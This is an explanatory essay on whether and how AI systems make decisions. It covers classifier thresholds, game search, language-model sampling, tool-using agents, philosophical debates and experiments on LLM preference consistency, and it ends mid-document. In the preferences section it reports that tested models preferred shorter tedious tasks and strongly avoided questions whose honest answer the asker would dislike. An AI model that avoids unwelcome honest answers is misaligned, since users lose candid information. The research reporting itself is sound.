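# What it means for an AI system to make a decision, and how well AI systems decide

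## How AI systems produce the outputs that people call decisions

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems screen job applicants, flag card payments as possible fraud, recommend treatments and carry out office tasks, and people commonly describe this as making decisions. People could naturally say "The AI rejected the application" about several quite different events.

AI can play a part in rejecting a job applicant in several ways. A program may score the application, and if the score is below the employer's cutoff, software may send a refusal before anyone opens the file. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this sequence in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). A hiring manager may see a red label beside the applicant's name and click "reject" after a glance. A recruiter may paste the CV into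 a chatbot, ask for a verdict and follow it. Or an AI system with access to the employer's records may change the applicant's status and send the email, with no person involved that day.

The event that people call a decision depends a good deal on how the AI system works. This section examines four designs: a classifier with a threshold, a game program that searches ahead, a language model that samples text, and an AI agent that calls tools in a loop.

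### A classifier with a threshold

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. To build one for loans, developers fit the program to the records of earlier borrowers, using inputs such as income, existing debts and missed payments. For each new applicant, it then computes a probability, p, that the applicant will default. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, distinguishes the statistical problem of estimating how likely it is to rain tomorrow from the decision problem of whether to take an umbrella. In lending, a threshold turns the estimate into a decision. The lender refuses the loan if p is above the threshold and grants it if p is below.

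Where the threshold should lie depends on what the two possible errors cost. A false alarm is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. A miss is a loan to someone who defaults. Suppose that correct outcomes cost nothing. Refusing is then a mistake only if the applicant would have repaid, so its expected cost (the cost weighted by its probability) is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). The expected cost of lending is p × C(miss). Refusing is the cheaper course when

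(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss),

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

Elkan (2001) derived the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) restates it. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. For an applicant with a 15% risk of default, refusing has an expected cost of 0.85 and lending has an expected cost of 1.35, so the rule is to refuse, even though this person would very probably repay.

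The costs can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. If it approves the payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the payment is legitimate. If it refuses, it gains $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 0.15, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 0.04.

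A person set those costs, because the borrowers' records don't show that a default is nine times as bad as a lost customer. If nobody sets the costs, the software's standard cut-off applies. In scikit-learn it is 0.5, which is right only when both errors are equally bad. That would be far too high for doctors looking for tumours, since a missed cancer is much worse than a further test.

*Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, from scikit-learn, shows how much the threshold matters. It uses 1,000 German credit records and treats a bad loan as five times as costly as a wrongly refused one. With the threshold at 0.5, errors on the test applicants cost 232 units. A search for the lowest-cost threshold arrived at 0.02, which reduced the cost to 134. The probabilities were the same in both runs, but many more people were labelled bad risks at 0.02. The formula would have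 set the threshold at 1/6, about 0.17, but it assumes accurate probabilities, and the gap between 0.17 and 0.02 suggests that this model's were not very accurate.

### A game program that searches ahead

A program that plays chess or checkers can look ahead, because the rules of the game fix what each move leads to. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores each of the final positions by how good it is for the program's side. Older programs calculated the score with a formula that people wrote, such as a weighted count of pieces. Many newer ones use a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, developers tune by training.

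The program then works backwards, assuming that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the program has two moves. After move A, the opponent can choose between positions worth +5 and −3 to the program. After move B, the choices are +1 and +2. Move A therefore counts as −3 and move B as +1, so the program plays B, even though A could lead to the +5 position. Programmers call this rule minimax, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program used it in the 1950s.

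A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead two moves for each side means about 1.5 million lines of play. Some programs skip branches that cannot affect the result. If such a program has examined B first, it can drop A as soon as it finds the −3 reply. Others, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, search mainly the moves that look promising so far.

The loan classifier computes one number about one person and does not represent what would happen after a refusal. The game program represents the alternatives and their consequences, and compares them as its last step.

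### A language model that samples text

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that under controlled conditions the same text always yields the same probabilities. Separate software, called the decoder, then selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

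Suppose a recruiter's prompt (the text that goes into the model) ends with "Recommendation:" and the model gives "reject" a probability of 0.7 and "interview" 0.3. Sampling means choosing between them at random with those probabilities. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1, and if it is below 0.7, the output is "reject". If the recruiter submits the same CV ten times, about three runs will recommend an interview.

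A setting called temperature, T, changes the odds before the draw. In effect, the decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 0.84 and 0.16. At a temperature of 2 the gap narrows to 0.60 and 0.40. At 0.1 "reject" comes up 99.98% of the time, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the more likely option approaches 100%. A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting software usually just takes the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Even then, a commercial service may give different answers to the same prompt. Hydari and Iqbal explain that servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can shift the scores very slightly, which is enough to flip a near tie.

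The temperature setting can change what happens to people, even though it "does not change what the model knows", as Hydari and Iqbal write in *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They describe an invented customer-service system whose next token is one of four actions: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. From the same scores, the probability of denial is 1.9% at temperature 1, about 0.1% at 0.5 and about 8% at 2. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With that total at 80% and the temperature at 1, only looking up the order and escalating the case remain, so the system cannot deny the request.

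Developers who build on a model do not always control these settings. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many firms' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores both temperature and top-p. In the thread *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing that one GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1.

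The probabilities come from training, which starts with next-token prediction. Developers feed the network enormous amounts of text written by people and, at each position, adjust its weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.20 if the model gave the right token 0.3 and about 0.36 if it gave it 0.7. The model always predicts from the true preceding text, never from its own output, a procedure called teacher forcing (Keshet, 2026, *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*). After this stage, a probability of 0.7 for "reject" is an estimate of how likely a text like this one is to continue with that word, not of how likely the applicant is to be bad at the job.

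Later training by reinforcement changes what the number represents. The model now generates whole answers, which are scored, for example, by a second model that imitates human ratings or by an automatic check of whether a program runs or a sum is correct. The training software then raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring answers and lowers it for the rest. This stage trains the model on its own samples, so Keshet's statement that training makes no use of sampling is true of next-token prediction but not of reinforcement. If raters preferred cautious verdicts on thin CVs, the 0.7 will partly reflect their preference.

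Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Developers first got it by asking for it in the prompt, and they now use reinforcement learning to train many models to produce it at length. Like any other token, each reasoning token joins the text from which the network computes the next probabilities. Once the model has written "the post requires a driving licence and the CV lists none", the probability of "reject" may change considerably. Because the decoder samples the reasoning too, two runs can produce different reasoning and different answers. Some developers therefore run the model several times and have a program take the most common answer. If each run independently has a 0.7 chance of ending in "reject", a majority of five will end that way about 84% of the time, which is close to the probability for a single run at a temperature of 0.5.

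### An AI agent that calls tools in a loop

An AI agent is a model, now usually a language model, that other software runs in a loop with access to tools. A tool might search a database, edit a file or send an email. The developer writes a description of each tool, which goes into the prompt along with the user's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The model generates text, which is either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. If it is a tool request, the software carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool request, which may take hundreds of rounds.

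When a model uses a tool, it still only produces text. It writes the name of the tool and the details to fill in, and the developer's program or Anthropic's servers run it. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic tells developers in *How tool use works*. Developers decide which tools the model can request and, to some extent, when it requests them, as Anthropic's *Define tools* explains. Anthropic has also trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, so Claude calls those more reliably than developers' own equivalents.

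When an AI system uses tools, chance in the sampling step can affect what the system does as well as what it writes. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service case, a difference of one token can lead one run to request an order lookup and another to request that the dispute be escalated. The tool calls then return different results, which go into each run's next prompt, and the runs diverge further.

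Engineers have their own uses for the word "decide". *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the software around one agent as a cycle of named phases. In the "Decide" phase, the software takes the output the model has already produced and routes it either to a tool or to final delivery.

### Where a decision might be said to occur

We can tell the candidate places apart by asking what someone would have to change to reverse the outcome. The loan applicant with the 15% risk would get the money if a different model put the risk at 8%. The applicant would also get it if the lender judged a default to be only four times as bad as a lost customer, which would raise the threshold to 20%. If the software sent refusals to a clerk first, the clerk might overrule this one. The table marks the corresponding places in all four designs.

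| System | In the model | In the threshold or selection rule | In the surrounding software | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Computes the probability | Compares it with the cut-off | Sends the refusal or queues the case for review | Set the error costs; may confirm each case |
| Game program | Values the positions | Takes the move with the best guaranteed value | Generates the moves and stops at a set depth | Wrote the search and chose its limits |
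| Language model | Computes the token probabilities | Temperature, top-p or greedy decoding | Draws the token; may take a vote over several runs | Chose what training rewards; write the prompt; act on the text |
| AI agent | Writes the tool request | Sampling settings and permission rules | Reads the request and runs the tool | Choose the tools and grant access; may approve actions |

More than one step in a process can reasonably be called the decision. *Recruitment rewired*, for which the ICO took evidence from over 30 employers, gives an example in its chapter *Meaningful human involvement*. A tool marks candidates red, amber or green, using weights that the recruiter set. The manager has been told to review everyone but reads mainly the green candidates' applications, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Most of the employers regarded tools like this as support for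 decisions made by their staff. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as automated, even though the manager clicks to reject them, but the legal consequences are a separate matter.

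## Selecting an option and deciding between options

When the hiring manager glances at a red-labelled candidate and clicks "reject", she determines what happens to the application. People might still disagree about whether she made a decision, since she hardly considered the alternative. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor distinguished two senses of "making a decision" that help clarify this disagreement.

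In the narrow sense, making a decision means selecting a course of action, however the selection came about. In Moor's example, if a magician asks you to take any card and you take one, you have made a decision. In the broad sense, making a decision means finding the possible courses of action, evaluating them and selecting one on that basis. The manager who glanced and clicked made a decision only in the narrow sense. She would have made one in the broad sense if she had read the application and weighed an interview against a rejection.

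Moor used the distinction to answer the objection that a computer makes decisions only in the sense that a person can make them by flipping a coin. On this view, a computer can select an option, but it is not the kind of thing that can investigate and evaluate options. Moor was willing to dismiss some talk of computers deciding as jargon, such as when a programmer says that a program "decides" whether two strings of characters match. But he did not think that talk of a checkers program deciding could be dismissed in the same way.

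### The argument from checkers

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which picks its move by minimax, has to evaluate unfinished positions because it cannot follow every line to the end of the game. Samuel estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. Moor's argument about the program goes as follows:

1. A decision in the broad sense consists of finding the available courses of action, evaluating them and selecting one on the basis of the evaluation.
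2. When its turn comes, the program works out which moves are available.
3. It evaluates them by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions that could result.
4. It plays the move that comes out best.
5. Therefore, the program makes a decision in the broad sense.

Anyone can check the steps about the program by reading its code. A critic therefore has to argue either that the definition in step 1 leaves something out, such as consciousness (which Moor considered and rejected), or that a program "evaluates" moves only in a weaker sense of the word.

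The second complaint usually concerns the way the program scores a position. It uses a polynomial, which here is a sum of features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. A toy version might be

score = 2 × (lead in pieces) + 3 × (lead in kings) + 1 × (lead in available moves).

Suppose move A would leave the program one piece ahead, level on kings and one available move behind. A then scores 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. If move B would leave it level on pieces and available moves but one king ahead, B scores 3, so the program plays B. The critic says the program has only found that 3 is larger than 1 and hasn't judged anything about checkers.

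Moor replied that a person could choose moves with the same formula, though more slowly. A club player who worked it out in pencil before every move would still be deciding where to move. So using a formula doesn't by itself mean that the program isn't deciding.

The reply answers that objection, but the critic has another. The club player adopted the formula because she wants to win, and she can throw the card away. Suppose she gives the card and the numbers for each move to a clerk who has never heard of checkers, and the clerk tells her which total is highest. Most people would say that the player decides where to move and the clerk does the arithmetic, and perhaps the program is more like the clerk than the player.

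Moor's general view of computers suggests an answer. At one level a computer is a physical system, and even saying that it does arithmetic means interpreting its physical states as numbers. Someone who accepts that interpretation has little reason to reject a further one, in which the numbers stand for kings and pieces and the program compares moves. The program also does much more of the work than the clerk, since it generates the moves, applies the rules and scores the results. It still lacks the club player's wish to win and her freedom to stop playing. Moor's definition requires neither, but Joseph Weizenbaum thought something of this kind mattered a great deal.

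### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, thought that deciding is a kind of computation, which people can program, while choosing comes from judgment. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that "instrumental reason", or reasoning about how to reach a given goal, can make decisions, but insisted that "there is all the difference between deciding and choosing" (quoted in Berry's *The Limits of Computation*, 2023).

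Whether this is a real difference depends on what judgment adds to computation. Weizenbaum's book suggests several answers, some more convincing than others.

One argument against saying that computers make judgments is that a calculation can have only one result. In a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum would not call a decision reached by logic alone a "judgment", because it would be "a logical process which could have only one outcome". But a language model with the temperature at 1 may recommend an interview on one run and a rejection on the next, from the same CV. Random sampling makes both outcomes possible without giving the model any judgment. Weizenbaum would probably have agreed, since he described computers that make judicial decisions as flipping coins in very sophisticated ways.

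Another answer is that judgment doesn't require numbers. The Social Science Research Council's entry on *Computer Power and Human Reason* gives the example of apples and oranges, which a person can compare without first converting each into quantities. This fairly describes how people differ from Samuel's program, which has to express a king and an ordinary piece in the same unit before it can compare them. It fits language models less well, because a model asked whether to take a better-paid job or stay near a sick parent can discuss both considerations without putting a number on either. The underlying network computes with numbers, but a scientist can also describe the firing of brain cells in numbers, so numbers at that level can't be what separates calculation from judgment.

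The phrase "instrumental reason" suggests a better answer, that deciding takes the goal as given and choosing settles what the goal should be. Samuel's program only searches for a way to win, while a grandmother at the same board might consider whether to let a child win or stop playing because dinner is ready. This difference is real, but it doesn't separate people from computers, because the grandmother is also only deciding, in Weizenbaum's sense, when she plays in a tournament and works out how to trap a king.

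Weizenbaum therefore needed a further argument to show that computers cannot choose. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his reply to a hostile review by McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, he wrote that he saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he argued that its intelligence must remain alien to ours in a certain range of human affairs, because a computer has not had a human upbringing and gets its knowledge from a different experience of the world.

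Moor answered that this objection confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may treat the members of a community better than anyone in it could, and a computer that never has a bacterial infection may still make good decisions about infections. These examples work because everyone involved wants the patient to recover. They are less helpful when the decision is about which goals to have, and Moor himself would not let computers decide our basic goals.

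The distinction between choosing and deciding is useful when it separates settling which goal to pursue from working out how to reach it. When people use "choosing" for whatever humans do and "deciding" for whatever computers do, they only rename the difference between humans and computers. Weizenbaum did not keep to his own vocabulary, since he also wrote that computers "can make psychiatric judgments".

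Language models make it harder to distinguish means from ends. A user who asks "What should I do with my savings?" has not said whether safety matters more than growth. A model that recommends government bonds has, in effect, supplied part of the goal. Its leaning towards safety comes from its training, but that may not show that it merely applied a goal other people gave it, because people also get many of their goals from parents and teachers, and we don't usually conclude that they never choose.

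### Picking when there is no reason to choose

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser also distinguished choosing from a lesser kind of selection in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing", but they used the word differently from Weizenbaum. To choose, in their sense, is to select an option because a reason favours it, while to pick is to select an option when no reason favours it over the others. In an example that Ullmann-Margalit gave later, someone offers you one candy from a bowl of what you take to be identical candies. You have a reason to take a candy, but no reason to take one rather than another.

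The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's papers, mentions two much older examples: Al-Ghazali's hungry man with two identical dates, and Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally good piles of hay. Identical options are rare, but picking is common, because we often don't know of any differences between the options or don't care about the ones we know of. People cope by making what Ullmann-Margalit called second-order decisions, decisions about how to decide. For example, a shopper might always take the left-hand can of soup. Pettigrew explains that she adopted this habit because the cans were all the same to her, so an observer would be wrong to conclude that she likes left-hand cans better.

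Picking differs from making a narrow decision, although Moor's card trick is an example of both. A shopper may compare the price, weight and date on two cans, find no difference and take the left one. She has gone through a broad decision process and ended by picking. The checkers program does the same when two moves tie for the highest score and it takes the one it generated first. Conversely, a reason can favour one option even when nobody compares the options. A cyclist who brakes for a child in the road has a good reason to brake but evaluates no alternatives.

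It is debatable whether the checkers program chooses a move when the scores differ. Saving a king helps to win the game, which is a reason to make a move that does so. The program's score reflects that reason, so the program makes the move when the reason is present and would probably make another if it were absent. Critics will say that the reason belongs to Samuel, who wanted a program that wins.

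### The people behind the rule

In *Articulation of Decision Responsibility*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Robin Hill extends that criticism to all talk of programs deciding. Hill argues that a program "implements decisions made elsewhere". COMPAS, for example, is a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit further crimes. When journalists report that COMPAS has decided that one offender is a greater risk than another, they leave out the staff at Northpointe, the company behind it, who selected the factors, expressed them in numbers and ranked their importance. The first offender got a higher number as a result of applying those choices.

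Hill applies the view to harder examples. Some trading programs sell a share when it has lost a certain percentage of its value. Many such programs together can produce results that nobody expected, but Hill replies that somebody decided in advance that selling at that point made sense. In deep learning, training adjusts the numbers in a neural network, and nobody writes an explicit rule. But Hill argues that the designers selected the example inputs and outputs the network had to match, or at least decided to look for regularities in the data.

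Hill's worry is partly practical. If people think that the program decides, they may get confused about who is liable for the result, and they may try to persuade or "tame" a program that they should refuse to use for that purpose. In a similar complaint from 1987, which Berry also quotes, Weizenbaum said that computer scientists who speak readily of systems that see, decide and judge become less able to assess their own work and to notice what others will use it for. Moor, who thought that computers do make decisions, still gave an example of the problem. A company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only worked out which 20% of the employees have the least seniority.

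It is hard to speak more carefully because English has few verbs for what programs do that don't suggest a mind. It does have them for mechanical parts, as when we say that a wheel wobbles or a fuel line clogs. Hill considers "fulfills" and "derives" for programs, finds them lame, and settles on "the result of the programmed assumptions is that X".

Hill is right that such talk can hide people's role, but it doesn't follow that programs never decide. His view fits the trading program well. Whoever wrote "sell after a 10% loss" had already settled what to do in that situation, and the program only had to detect when it arose. Samuel settled how his program would look for moves but not which moves it would make, and he had never seen most of the positions it would meet. The program set the final weights by adjusting them over many games, some against itself, and it tried out different features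 from a stock of them. Moor reports that it improved from poor play to beating a champion.

Hill also argues that a program contains no point of unpredictable choice, since the code determines every step, including how it generates "random" numbers. But if human brains also follow physical laws, the same argument might show that people never decide anything. Many philosophers also think that a person can make a genuine choice even if earlier events determined it.

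It is difficult to say whose decision a language model is implementing. When a model recommends one antibiotic over another, perhaps none of the people who chose its training text, rewards and prompt instructions ever considered that antibiotic for that kind of patient. Hill's wording would suggest that someone had programmed an assumption about it. It is still good practice to name the people who built and used the system, and someone who agrees with Moor can do that too.

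### Six cases

The table applies these distinctions to six cases. Hill does not discuss all of them, so the last column extends Hill's view to the rest.

| Case | Narrow decision? | Broad decision? | Picking or choosing? | Who decided, if Hill is right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin flip | Yes | No | Picking, if the reasons are balanced | The person who agreed to follow the coin |
| A thermostat | Yes, on or off | No | A reason favours one option, but the device doesn't weigh it | The person who set the temperature |
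| Samuel's checkers program | Yes | Yes, by Moor's definition | Picking if scores tie; otherwise arguably choosing | Samuel |
| A credit score | Only with a cut-off | Depends on whether the software evaluates both options | A reason favours one option | The lender and the developers |
| A language model asked to pick a number | Yes | Not on the evidence of the answer | Picking | The developers and the user |
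| A language model asked to pick a treatment | Yes | Depends on how it reached the answer | A reason usually favours one option | The developers, and whoever follows the advice |

A coin toss is a simple example of selecting an option without deciding between options, because the coin doesn't find or evaluate any. If two friends can't agree on a restaurant and toss a coin, they have made a second-order decision to leave the choice to chance.

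Unlike a coin, a thermostat responds to its surroundings. When set to 19 degrees, it turns the heating on if the room is colder than that. But it doesn't evaluate the options, and nothing in it represents what would happen if the heating stayed off. There is therefore less reason to say that it makes a broad decision than that the checkers program does.

The credit score is a harder case. A score alone doesn't select an option, and software can use it to refuse a loan in two ways. For the applicant with the 15% risk, the software might just check that 0.15 is above the cut-off of 0.1, much as a thermostat checks the temperature. Or it might calculate the expected costs of refusing and of lending, and take the cheaper option.

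The two versions refuse exactly the same people, but only the second evaluates both options. A change in the algebra can turn a narrow decision into something close to a broad one because it changes who does the evaluating. In the version with the cut-off, a person compared the costs in advance and reduced the comparison to the number 0.1, so Hill's description fits this version better. In the other version, the software makes the comparison for each applicant, although people still supplied the costs and the two options.

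When a user asks a language model for any number between 1 and 10, the model has no reason to prefer one number to another. If it answers 7 on most runs, that doesn't show that it has found something good about 7, just as the shopper's habit doesn't show that she likes left-hand cans. But the shopper adopted her habit to save effort, while the model's tendency is a by-product of training. If the user adds that the number must be prime, the model has a reason to exclude 8, but it still has to pick among 2, 3, 5 and 7.

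MYCIN, an older program that Moor discusses, advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It asked about laboratory results, allergies and kidney function, then applied more than 200 rules, each of which stated some conditions and the conclusion to draw from them. It could also show the doctor how it had reached a conclusion, and anyone who wondered whether it took the patient's allergies into account could look at the rules.

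A language model asked the same question may list three drugs, discuss the risks of each for this patient and recommend one. The comparison may have made no difference to the recommendation, even though the answer reads like the record of a broad decision, because the network may already have favoured that drug before writing it. If the model just names a drug, there is no written comparison to examine, although the network may have made an equivalent comparison internally.

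The coin, the thermostat and the number leave little to argue about, as long as "decision" means no more than selection. The dispute over the checkers program is about the concept of a decision. Moor, Weizenbaum and Hill could agree on every line of its code and still disagree about whether a decision-maker needs goals of its own, and whether the person who wrote a procedure has thereby made the decisions it produces. The dispute over the credit score is about whether the software did the evaluating or the people who set it up did. The treatment case raises the conceptual questions too, but it also depends on whether the model would have recommended the same drug without the comparison, which nobody can learn by reading the answer.

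## Preferences, and whether language models have consistent ones

Moor's definition of a broad decision requires the decision-maker to evaluate the options but doesn't specify how to weigh them. In decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, to decide is to take the option with the highest expected utility, given what you believe and want. On this account a decision-maker needs preferences, and since 2025 researchers have run many experiments to test whether language models have consistent ones.

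### Expected utility

The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the decision-maker wants it. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(option) = p₁ × u(outcome₁) + p₂ × u(outcome₂) + …

Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain. Staying dry without carrying an umbrella is worth 10 to you, carrying one is worth 8 whatever the weather, and getting soaked is worth 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 8 and leaving it has 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so taking it is the better choice. If the chance of rain were 10%, leaving it would have an expected utility of 9 and would be the better choice, even though your preferences hadn't changed. The lender's rule for refusing loans works the same way, with costs in place of utilities.

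Nobody is born with an 8 for umbrellas, so the numbers have to come from somewhere. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get them from a person's preferences between lotteries, which are options with known probabilities. The preferences have to satisfy four conditions, or axioms, which Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, later used to test language models:

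- Completeness: of any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if you prefer a concert to a film and the film to a night at home, you prefer the concert to the night at home.
- Continuity: there is some chance of the concert, with a night at home otherwise, that you would find exactly as good as the film for certain.
- Independence: if you prefer the concert to the film, you also prefer a coin toss between the concert and a dinner to a coin toss between the film and the same dinner.

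Continuity lets us turn preferences into numbers. We can give the concert a utility of 1 and the night at home a utility of 0. If you like the film exactly as much as a 70% chance of the concert and a 30% chance of the night at home, the film has a utility of 0.7. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a temperature scale, but once you have set them, your preferences determine the other utilities.

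Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if your preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function that ranks all lotteries by expected utility in the order you prefer them. The converse is also true. Theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) points out that such theorems are useful for testing AI systems. Researchers can check a system's choices against the axioms to find out whether any goal would make sense of them, without guessing the goal or knowing the right answers.

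The theorem shows that someone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, but she may never have calculated it. The film gets 0.7 because of what she would choose, so her utilities summarise her preferences and don't explain them. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't make her goals good, since someone who consistently preferred more suffering to less could satisfy them all.

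It also doesn't show that anyone ought to obey the axioms. That takes a separate argument, usually that breaking them can cost you money. If you prefer the concert to the film, the film to a night at home, and a night at home to the concert, a ticket dealer can charge you a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until you run out of money.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that lead many sensible people to break the independence axiom. In the usual version, you draw one of 100 numbered tickets. You choose between A and B and, separately, between C and D.

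| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, because they don't want to risk a certain million. They also choose D, because a 10% chance of winning is almost as good as an 11% chance and the prize is five times as big. Each choice looks reasonable, but no utility function fits both. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0. Preferring A to B then means that

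u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m), so 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m).

Preferring D to C means that 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m), which is the exact opposite.

The last column of the table shows where the conflict comes from. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so by the independence axiom those tickets shouldn't affect either choice. If you cover that column, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

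A defender of A and D can reply that ending up with nothing is worse after turning down a certain million. If "nothing, with regret" is a separate outcome with a lower utility, the choices fit expected utility. Many people would feel this regret, but if we may always redescribe the outcomes afterwards, no choice could ever break the axioms. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) describes another reading, from the philosopher Isaac Levi. On his view, a person may be unable to rank some of the options, and then the Allais choices don't violate independence. So we can't tell which axiom to blame even when we find a clear inconsistency.

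### From consistent choices to preferences

Someone could use this theory to argue that language models have what it takes to decide:

1. To decide is to take the option one prefers, so a system needs preferences to decide.
2. If a system's choices fit a utility function, that is evidence that it has preferences.
3. The choices of some language models fit a utility function.
4. Therefore, there is evidence that some language models have the preferences that deciding requires.

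In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) defend something close to the last three steps. They conclude from models' choices that value systems have emerged in them "in a meaningful sense".

Step 1 is false for decisions in the narrow sense, since the shopper who takes the left-hand can has no preference between the cans. It is more plausible for decisions that involve weighing options, but even then the preferences can be someone else's. A buyer for a school canteen may weigh price against nutrition as the school told her to, without caring much about either. A model can likewise apply a user's priorities. Its own preferences, if it has any, matter most when the user hasn't given it any priorities, as with the question about what to do with savings.

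The word "preference" also has a weaker meaning, a disposition to choose one thing over another, and a stronger one that involves caring which one you get. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) explicitly use the weaker meaning in *AI Revealed Preferences*, so they can avoid asking whether models are conscious. Step 2 is close to true by definition under the weaker meaning but needs a good deal of support under the stronger one, and much of the dispute is about whether the experiments provide it.

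### How consistent the choices are

Step 3 is the easiest to test. Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made them answer "A" or "B". Because a model may answer differently on different runs, the researchers gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ², instead of a single number. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

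P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had more consistent preferences by two other measures. The first was how often a model's choices formed a cycle, in which it chose x over y, y over z and z over x. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. The second was how closely the utility of a lottery matched the average utility of its prizes, which the theorem requires to be equal. The two came closer together as models got larger.

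Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, which makes the models look more consistent than a user might find them. If a model answers "A" both times, regardless of which option is labelled A, the pooled result is an even split, which counts as indifference. Tak and colleagues counted the same behaviour as a violation of completeness. Either treatment is defensible, because an indifferent shopper may also take whatever is on the left, but a user who asks only once gets an answer that depends on the order.

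Another complaint is that the models in that experiment only stated preferences and never faced the consequences. Wang and colleagues therefore had 20 models from 10 providers carry out whichever task each model chose. In one experiment, a model chose between doing, for example, 10 or 20 items of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

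In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They preferred explaining concepts to making ethical judgments or recommending products, and they strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't like. Most models would choose their favourite type of question over their least favourite at least 97% of the time. Cyclic preferences were again rarer in more capable models. Several models strongly favoured either the first or the second question because of its position, and the researchers removed this bias statistically.

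Wang and colleagues compare their design to economics experiments that give people a reason to reveal what they really want. If you have to eat the dessert you pick, you have a reason to pick the one you like, because you care what you eat. Having to alphabetise 160 words gives a model a reason to choose honestly only if it cares what it does, and whether it cares is part of what we wanted to find out. The experiment does show that the patterns survive when real work follows, which a questionnaire can't show.

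Consistency is also harder to find when models answer with amounts of money. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models what a described person would pay for flights, flats and hotel rooms, and no single utility function fitted the answers. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, though, and a model could do that badly while making consistent choices of its own.

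### Whether reasoning helps

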